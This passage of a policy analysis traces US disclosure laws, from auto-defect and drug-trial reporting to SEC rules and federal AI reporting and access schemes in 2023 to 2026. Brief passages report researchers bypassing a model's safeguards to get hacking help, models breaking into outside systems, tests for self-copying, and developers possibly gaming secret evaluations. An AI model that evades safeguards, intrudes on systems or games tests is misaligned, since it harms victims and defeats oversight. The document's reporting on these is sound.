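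Companies and consumer groups then fought for five years over who could see the reports. Public Citizen wanted all of them public. Business groups wanted NHTSA to withhold some or all of the data, as NHTSA's *Confidential business information* recounts. Some said that Congress had intended secrecy. Others predicted that publication would help competitors or leave the agency with less information. The last argument has some merit, because a company with a generous warranty receives more claims and so looks worse than a rival with a stingy one, and a company that fears bad publicity may make it harder for customers to complain.

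In *Confidential Business Information* (2003), NHTSA refused to keep everything secret but protected several large categories of data. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2006 because NHTSA had not notified the public that it was considering such a rule, according to Public Citizen's *Court Strikes Down Transportation Department Rule Denying Access to Auto Industry* (2006). The ruling was only procedural, and NHTSA proposed similar protections later that year and adopted them in October 2007. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Highway Safety Administration To Keep Much Tire Safety Information Sealed* (2007) listed consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports among the protected data.

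Tire makers also sued to keep reports of deaths, injuries and property damage secret. They lost in 2008, when an appeals court held that freedom of information law applied to those reports (Public Citizen's *Court Upholds Public Access to Crash Data* describes the ruling). But complaints and warranty claims stayed secret, and these were more useful because they usually accumulate before anybody dies. Only NHTSA and the manufacturer could notice a pattern in them.

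Neither acted on the pattern in General Motors' small cars. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began its recalls in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) linked the switch to more than 110 deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* put the number at 124 or more.

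NHTSA had the relevant information as early as 2007. Its staff had noticed that air bags were failing to inflate in these cars and had considered an investigation, but the agency decided against one. It also did not follow up a report it had from a Wisconsin state trooper, who had investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and suggested that the position of the ignition switch might explain why the air bags had not worked.

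The form of the data made the connection harder to see. Manufacturers sorted problems into 24 component categories, which is too few according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*. Two companies could file a stalled engine under different headings, and NHTSA did not check for consistency. A single defect that caused stalling in some cars and air bag failure in others could therefore appear as two unremarkable totals. According to the same group's summary of the audit, NHTSA also did no statistically valid analysis, trained its staff poorly and set aside 90 percent of consumer complaints after a first screening. The system was meant to give early warning of defects, but the Inspector General's office told the Senate that NHTSA preferred to investigate problems that already looked likely to end in a recall.

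GM had more information than NHTSA and handled it worse. Its engineers knew early on that the cars stalled but treated this as an inconvenience for customers, not a safety defect. In 2006 GM fitted a better switch without changing the part number, so anyone comparing older and newer cars would have assumed the part was the same. The change came to light only because the parents of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who died in a Cobalt, sued GM, and an engineer working for their lawyer took the switches apart.

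Some manufacturers also failed to report. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million for leaving 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports over eleven years. NHTSA received Honda's reports every quarter but did not notice that most of the claims were missing. An agency that receives confidential incident reports, as California's now does for AI, needs an independent source to check them against.

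Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in 2014, roughly twice the previous record. Fear of a scandal like GM's probably explains more of this than the reports do, since carmakers had already been filing them for eleven years. The Inspector General made 17 recommendations to NHTSA, and in October 2016 the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee was still asking how many the agency had carried out. Congress did raise the maximum fine for a series of related violations from $35 million to $105 million.

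### Drug trial results

A company that tests a drug learns the results first and may prefer to keep them secret. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, concealed evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behavior among them, as The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* recounts. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had entered in a public registry at the start.

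Readers can learn from a trial's registration that it exists, but not what it found. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 required both registration and the reporting of results. The sponsor, which is the company, university or other organization that runs the trial, must post a summary of the results on the government site ClinicalTrials.gov, even if the drug fails. The summary is due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers make the last measurement of the trial's main outcome.

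The duty does not apply to phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, or to early feasibility studies of devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site fall outside the law. Sponsors can also delay posting while they seek approval for a product. In 2007 Congress left open whether the duty should extend to products that the FDA had never approved, which are the most likely to have disappointing results. Officials took until late 2016 to publish a final rule that included them, over the objections of drug companies.

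The penalties look severe. A sponsor that ignores a formal notice for 30 days can be fined for each further day. The maximum was originally $10,000 a day. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts it at $14,724 after adjustment for inflation, or about $5.4 million a year for one trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, can also withhold grants.

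Results from the first trials covered by the final rule came due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) applied the rule's criteria to every trial in the registry, leaving out those whose status was unclear. By September 2019, results were due from 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 percent), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8 percent). The share reported on time stopped improving in July 2018.

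After allowing for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug companies, whose behavior had led to the law, as for universities, hospitals and other private sponsors. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4 percent of its trials on time. Sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few, probably because they employ people to handle the paperwork. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, also pointed to companies' dedicated staff (Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*).

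This makes much of the missing data look like neglect. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who advise sponsors, blame staff turnover, missed deadlines and confusion about who is responsible. But DeVito and colleagues also found that once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to ever report it. Some companies may have chosen not to report. Whatever the reason, doctors and researchers who pool trials lose the evidence.

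Reporting has improved since 2007, though it is hard to say by how much. A 2015 study found that sponsors had reported 13.4 percent of trials within a year, but it counted some trials that the law did not cover. Tidmarsh found that reporting improved after the final rule, especially for trials with NIH funding. In April 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no reported results. The share is 21.5 percent on an independent tracker, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*.

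The two figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. TranspariMED, a campaign group, calls the law badly written because FDA staff may have to search each trial's files before they can accuse anyone of breaking it. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a trial is covered, because that depends partly on whether it is part of an application to the FDA, which the registry keeps confidential.

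This kind of difficulty explains some of the FDA's caution, but hardly all of it. In the thirteen years to April 2026, the agency sent 232 preliminary notices, fewer than twenty a year. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table for July 2026 lists no fines and eight formal notices, which went to two doctors, an Italian foundation and five fairly small companies. By the independent tracker's estimate, the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines. In 2024, responding to a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but would not commit to fines (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

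Frustratingly, the notices work. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* recounts that Acceleron, a drug company, had published the results of an abandoned cancer drug in a paywalled journal in 2019, but posted them on the government site only after the FDA threatened it with a fine. Ocugen posted the results of a failed eye drug within 30 days of receiving its notice. UAEM also found that notices were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply.

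On March 30, 2026, the FDA finally tried low-cost reminders on a large scale. It emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, without first establishing whether the law covered each one. DeVito welcomed the messages but worried that they would be a one-off. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that in October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex.

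## Disclosure rules undone after they were enacted

The FDA barely enforces the law on drug trials, but the law's requirements remain in place. Since 2010, companies have had more success against four other US disclosure schemes. They lost the first vote on each scheme, then got much of it undone in court, by the agency that wrote the rules, or by a later Congress.

### Payments by oil and mining companies

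Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, required the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies report what they pay to governments. Supporters hoped that people in poor, oil-rich countries could then ask their leaders where the money had gone. Companies had to report payments for each "project", a word the Act did not define.

The SEC adopted its first rule in August 2012. The American Petroleum Institute and other business groups sued, and in July 2013 a federal judge threw the rule out. The judge held that the SEC had misread the Act as requiring it to publish each company's report. The judge also found that the SEC had given poor reasons for refusing an exemption in countries that forbid such disclosure, even though the agency thought the refusal might cost companies billions of dollars.

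The SEC took three years to replace the rule, and the charity Oxfam sued over the delay. The SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2016) again made each company's figures public and defined a project roughly as the work done under one contract.

This rule lasted less than eight months. Opponents argued that it would burden companies, slow job growth, help foreign competitors and exceed the SEC's authority, according to LawCast's *SEC Rules Requiring Disclosures for Resource Extraction Companies* (2021). In February 2017 Congress canceled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both houses strike down a recent rule if the president agrees. The agency may not then adopt a rule that is "substantially the same", as Mondaq's *Third Time's the Charm* explains. But Section 1504 was still law, so the SEC had to write a third rule that differed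 from the one it had thought best.

The SEC's December 2020 version lets a company combine contracts for the same resource and method of extraction within a country's major political subdivision. A company with three onshore oil contracts in one Nigerian state can report a single figure, so a villager can't tell how much came from the nearest well. The SEC also added exemptions for payments that a foreign law or an existing contract forbids companies to disclose, and companies can use them without asking the SEC first (GableGotwals' *SEC Adopts Final Rules for the Disclosure of Payments* (2020)). After a two-year transition, companies filed the first reports in 2024, fourteen years after Dodd-Frank.

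The SEC's reasons for the broader definition were compliance costs and possible harm to competition. The competition argument is less convincing than it sounds. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rules Implementing “Resource Payments” Disclosure Requirements of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2020) points out that the European Union, Norway and Canada already required more detail and that some companies had committed to providing it. The argument does have some force where companies compete with state-owned rivals that don't list their shares in any of these places.

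### Conflict minerals and the three speech tests

Section 1502 of Dodd-Frank also covered gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbors, where armed groups were funding themselves from the mines. Companies that needed these minerals for their products had to investigate the minerals' origin. If a company could not rule out that its minerals had financed armed groups, it had to describe the product as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" on its website and in a report to the SEC. A phone maker that had failed to trace its tin would have to use the same words as one that had traced its tin to a militia.

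The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In April 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld most of the rule but struck down the compulsory description as a violation of the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. The court confirmed its decision in August 2015.

US courts use three main tests for laws that compel companies to speak.

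- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for a government to pass. It takes its name from an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe other costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in an advertisement if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Some courts, including the D.C. Circuit, have since accepted other purposes.
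- *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about an electric utility's advertising, supplies the intermediate test for commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and it must show that the law directly advances that interest without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny usually applies when the speech isn't commercial and the law singles out a subject. The government must have a compelling interest and no workable alternative that burdens speech less. Few laws pass.

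The outcome often depends on which First Amendment test the court applies. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015), the majority held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and point-of-sale labels, not an annual report on a website. It added that the required description would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the government had not shown that the disclosure would help the Congolese. The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first and at least $207 million a year afterward, and it could not quantify the benefits. Some companies had stopped buying from the region, which put miners out of work.

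These were serious objections to the policy. But as a constitutional standard, the demand for proof is hard for any new disclosure law to meet, because nobody can measure the effects of information that companies have not yet published. Tushnet (2015), in *Nat'l Ass'n of Mfgrs v. SEC*, was troubled that the majority apparently would not let Congress settle a disputed question of fact.

The court had struck down only a few words, and Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment* describes the other requirements as intact, but the SEC's staff relaxed them in practice. After the 2014 decision, the staff told companies they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free, so most companies could skip it. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the detailed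 report on their suppliers. Companies still file under section 1502, but they face much less risk if they report little.

### The climate rule

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and their risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines the three standard categories of emissions. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else up and down the supply chain, such as the fuel a carmaker's customers burn. The proposal would have required every listed company to report Scopes 1 and 2, and many larger ones to report Scope 3 too.

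Scope 3 drew the fiercest opposition, including from farm groups, who feared that food companies would demand emissions data from every farm. The SEC dropped it from the final rule, which it adopted by three votes to two in March 2024. The rule required only larger companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and only if the emissions were material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important in deciding whether to buy or sell.

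Business groups and Republican state attorneys general sued despite these concessions, and in April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the courts had decided. After President Trump returned to office, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule, but it did not repeal it. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court handling the case, declined to strike the rule down for the SEC and in September put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.

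The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposed repealing the agency's climate disclosure rules, which have never taken effect. The agency received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and was still reviewing them at the end of August (Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026)).

The SEC's main argument is that Congress did not authorize dozens of pages of rules on a single subject such as climate. The 1933 Act lets the SEC add to the statutory list of disclosures anything "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Read alone, those words would cover almost anything, but the SEC now reads them in light of the list, which deals with a company's business, finances and management. The argument is respectable, and no court has ruled on it.

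The argument about cost is weaker against the final rule than against the proposal, because a company with immaterial emissions would not have had to report them. But companies would have had to describe their board's oversight of climate risks even if the risks were immaterial, and to include some storm and wildfire losses in their financial statements once the losses passed a threshold of 1 percent. Mark Uyeda, one of the commissioners who supported repeal, said that Congress knows how to tell the SEC to regulate emissions if it wants to, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

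### Which statements pass

California had meanwhile passed two climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report all three scopes of emissions, starting with Scopes 1 and 2 in 2026. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The US Chamber of Commerce challenged both as compelled speech.

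On November 9, 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to treat the laws' requirements differently. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Declines To Halt CARB's Scope 1 And 2 Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority treated Scopes 1 and 2 as commercial speech because they are standardized facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and found that they would probably pass the intermediate test. It applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3, which covers the conduct of independent suppliers and customers, and found that it would probably fail. The majority found that the risk reports, which require predictions and value judgments on a politically charged subject, would probably fail too.

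The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must still decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, and the dissenting judge would have blocked both laws entirely. But the majority's distinction is consistent with two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected drug companies' challenge to an Oregon law requiring reports on drug prices.

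| What the company must state | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that a lawyer's advertisement left out | Supreme Court, 1985 | Allowed under *Zauderer* |
| Country of origin on a package of meat | D.C. Circuit, 2014 | Allowed under *Zauderer* |
| Product "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | D.C. Circuit, 2015 | Struck down, even under the easier tests |
| How a platform defines and handles hate speech | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Probably fails strict scrutiny |
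| Economic information about a company's own drugs | Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Allowed as commercial speech |
| A company's own emissions | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Probably passes the intermediate test |
| Supply-chain emissions and climate risks | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Probably fails strict scrutiny |

A company is therefore most likely to escape a duty to characterize itself, predict the future or answer for other people's conduct. This suggests that a state can fairly safely require AI developers to disclose training compute and incident counts. A requirement to write about catastrophic risk looks more vulnerable, though it at least concerns the developer's own product. Courts have yet to settle how they will treat AI disclosures. xAI failed to get an injunction against California's training-data law and has appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

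The Ninth Circuit majority suggested regulating emissions directly as one alternative to requiring risk reports. Companies that defeat a disclosure law on free-speech grounds may therefore strengthen the case for regulating their conduct.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

Criminals can hide money in a company whose real owner appears in no public record. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners' names to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN would keep the names in a confidential database for investigators. Congress attached the Act to a defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto.

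Beneficial ownership reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Larger operating companies were mostly exempt, so the people who had to file were those such as plumbers and landlords, few of whom had anything to hide. Anyone who willfully failed to file could face daily fines and up to two years in prison. Small-business groups argued that Congress had no power to demand the information and that collecting it was an unreasonable search.

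Several courts blocked and unblocked the Corporate Transparency Act's ownership-reporting requirement shortly before the main deadline of January 1, 2025. On March 2 the Treasury announced that it would not penalize US companies. It exempted them later that month and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only some foreign companies registered in the US still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense", as National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) reports.

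In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Act, and the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government opposed the request in August 2026 and defended the Act, although it had just stopped applying it to almost everyone it covered. It also acknowledged that a future administration could bring the requirement back (National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026)). That administration would have to collect the information again, because FinCEN is deleting what Americans have already filed. Banks must still ask their business customers who owns them.

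### Why the rules failed

SEC officials often objected that these duties had little to do with the agency's mission of protecting investors. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC under President Obama, said in 2013 that she shared the aim of ending atrocities in Congo but questioned using securities law to pursue it. The D.C. Circuit quoted her when it ruled against the agency. An agency that doubts a rule's purpose will probably collect less evidence for it, and judges notice when evidence is thin. But this can't be the whole explanation, because fighting financial crime is FinCEN's job, and its ownership rule was cut back more than the conflict minerals rule.

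A shortage of committed users explains more about why these rules were undone. Most of the people the payments rule was meant to help live abroad and can't vote in US elections. Oxfam forced the SEC to write the rule but couldn't stop Congress from canceling it. Most of the investigators who used the ownership database work for governments, so they can't easily lobby against the Treasury. Investors who want climate data are richer and better organized, but many companies already give it to them voluntarily, and the SEC expects this to continue.

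Most of the rules also had little time to attract users. No company ever filed under the climate rule, and the ownership database was little more than a year old when the Treasury exempted US companies. By contrast, the public had been using data on factories' toxic emissions for seventeen years when the EPA tried to cut back the reporting. Opponents of a disclosure law therefore have good reason to seek delay, even when they expect to lose.

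Changes of administration explain the timing of the biggest reversals, in 2017 and 2025, but not the recent ruling against California or the court defeats of 2013 to 2015, when the SEC was defending its rules under the president who had signed Dodd-Frank.

New administrations could undo so much because Congress had given the agencies wide discretion. It didn't define a "project", it let the Treasury exempt whole classes of companies, and it never specifically ordered climate disclosure. Statutory requirements gave some protection. The SEC had to keep writing payments rules because section 1504 required them, whereas it can try to drop the climate rule altogether. The 1933 Act gave the regulator less discretion, allowing it to waive a listed item only if investors still received adequate information.

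AI changes so quickly that a compute threshold or list of tests fixed in a statute may be out of date within a year or two, and a legislature that has moved on to other issues may not update it. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting an agency tighten the threshold or add to the list, while requiring a new law to weaken either.

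## US federal reporting by executive order, 2023 to 2026

In Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, President Biden created the only federal duty so far to report AI training runs. The duty had no statute of its own to protect it, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports regular. In 2026 the Trump administration again sought access to frontier models, this time mostly through voluntary arrangements whose details it kept secret.

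### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These were large general-purpose models that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards. Each company had to report on three subjects:

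- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, the results a company reported had to include those of any tests it had run on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

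The order's interim thresholds covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who had a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40 percent, it would need about 29 days. Owners therefore had to report clusters that could train a frontier model within a month, whatever they planned to use them for.

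An executive order directs federal agencies, so Commerce needed a law that let it demand answers from companies. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president steer industry for national defense. The act also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the military. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year.

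On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS also administers US export controls, which became important two years later.

### The rule Commerce proposed

The survey collected answers only once. In September 2024, BIS proposed ongoing reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. Every quarter, a company would email BIS a notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above the threshold, that it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.

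BIS would then send questions on the same subjects as the order, and the company would have 30 days to reply. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that had filed a notice and had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

The proposal defined how to count training compute more carefully than most later laws. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the usual formula for training compute does, and it included later stages such as reinforcement learning in its definition of training. For clusters, BIS proposed raising the minimum speed of the network connecting the machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but dropping the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. Dropping that condition would have made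 it harder to avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over neighboring buildings.

BIS had to justify the reporting requirements as a matter of defense supply because of the law it was using. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites were coming to depend on AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies were producing enough models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also argued that the results of testing models for biological weapons risks would help the government prepare for adversaries who used the models.

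### Authority, cost and confidentiality

Critics attacked this justification. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, pointed out that the order relied on a Cold War law meant to ensure the nation's defense. The objection is that Congress wanted to let presidents secure military supplies and never agreed to let them monitor the safety of commercial software. Officials replied that the rule built on a long history of defense industry surveys (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024)).

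The government probably had the better argument, at least on the text. The Act lets the president require whatever information is "necessary or appropriate", and the rule would not have stopped anyone from training or releasing a model. The rule's weak point was that it created a permanent duty to answer open-ended questions about safety every quarter. That looks more like regulation than a survey does, and a court might have asked why the military needed all the answers. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

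The cost objection was weaker. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the companies newly reporting would together spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate was uncertain because BIS could also ask about topics beyond those listed. But even ten times as much work would have been a small expense for a company that could afford a training run of this size. Trump's campaign complained more broadly, promising to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation". Others wanted the rule to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked for wider quarterly reporting, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections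 of chips.

Companies had better reason to worry about what would happen to the information they reported. BIS itself called it "extremely sensitive". A single agency would have held the locations of the largest computing clusters, descriptions of how each developer guarded its weights, and lists of dangerous things its models could do. Egan, Simon and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, also warned in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* that BIS could use the reports to design new export controls. A developer might therefore supply evidence for restrictions on its own sales.

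The public would have learned very little. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. Even after the survey, BIS told the public only that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. The Act protects individual companies' answers, so BIS could probably have published totals, such as the number of runs above 10^26 operations in the past year or the share of developers that had tested for biological risks.

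### How the rule ended

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce had not adopted a final rule when Trump revoked the order. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

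Finishing the rule that autumn might not have saved it, because Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration, as it did with the oil and mining payments rule in 2017. But that would have taken a vote in both houses, while the president could end an unfinished rule with a signature. Only officials had ever read the reports, so investors and researchers lost no information they were used to having.

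The power to demand information under the Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order. A later president could have used it to send another survey, but Trump chose other methods.

### Access without a reporting duty

NIST had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for informing the public about the testing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order that would give the government more access.

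A May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before others received it. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

That order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, let the government examine it. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, so officials may have it for more than 30 days before the public does. The order states that nothing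 in its section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order cites no statutory authority, and that the administration could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without it.

Unlike the 2023 order, the new one gives officials a chance to test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's results. It is otherwise much narrower. It doesn't cover training plans, compute figures or descriptions of how a company protects its weights, and it applies to models based only on their hacking abilities. A developer could tell whether a training run would exceed the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but under the new order the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count.

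The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also points out that compute alone is a poor measure of danger. But neither point requires the government to hide the rest of the framework.

### Export controls against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the order, BIS used a much stronger power and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its new Fable 5 model and the model's restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse, and Amazon's chief executive had told officials. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's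 *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about whether the controls were necessary. An unnamed White House official said they came after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the government did not publish the letter containing the directive, as Hoefer (2026) complained within days in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The secrecy was particularly awkward because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, which led to a lawsuit, and without the evidence outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted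 for security reasons or out of a grudge.

It is also unclear whether export law covers the use of a model through the cloud. The rules deal with goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a frontier model's weights can stay in the United States while people all over the world use it, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The controls lasted nineteen days, which was too short for a court to decide the question.

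The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. DW, the German broadcaster, described these terms from a letter seen by Reuters. In the letter, the commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. The agreement gave Anthropic a duty to report misuse to the federal government, backed by a threat to its business far greater than any fine in the state AI laws. But the company and the department negotiated the terms in private, so other developers cannot tell what the government would expect of them.

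On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until July to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but its description fits what happened to these two companies that summer. It is less clear how far the system extends, since a smaller developer that ignored the framework might face no consequences.

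Officials had finished the framework by August 1 and briefed selected companies on it three days later. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House did not intend to publish it. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, and companies that were not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not establish which models it covers.

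### The accord and the December deadline

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

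Each signatory promised internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Monitoring during training goes beyond the June order, which deals with models close to release. But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* noted that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

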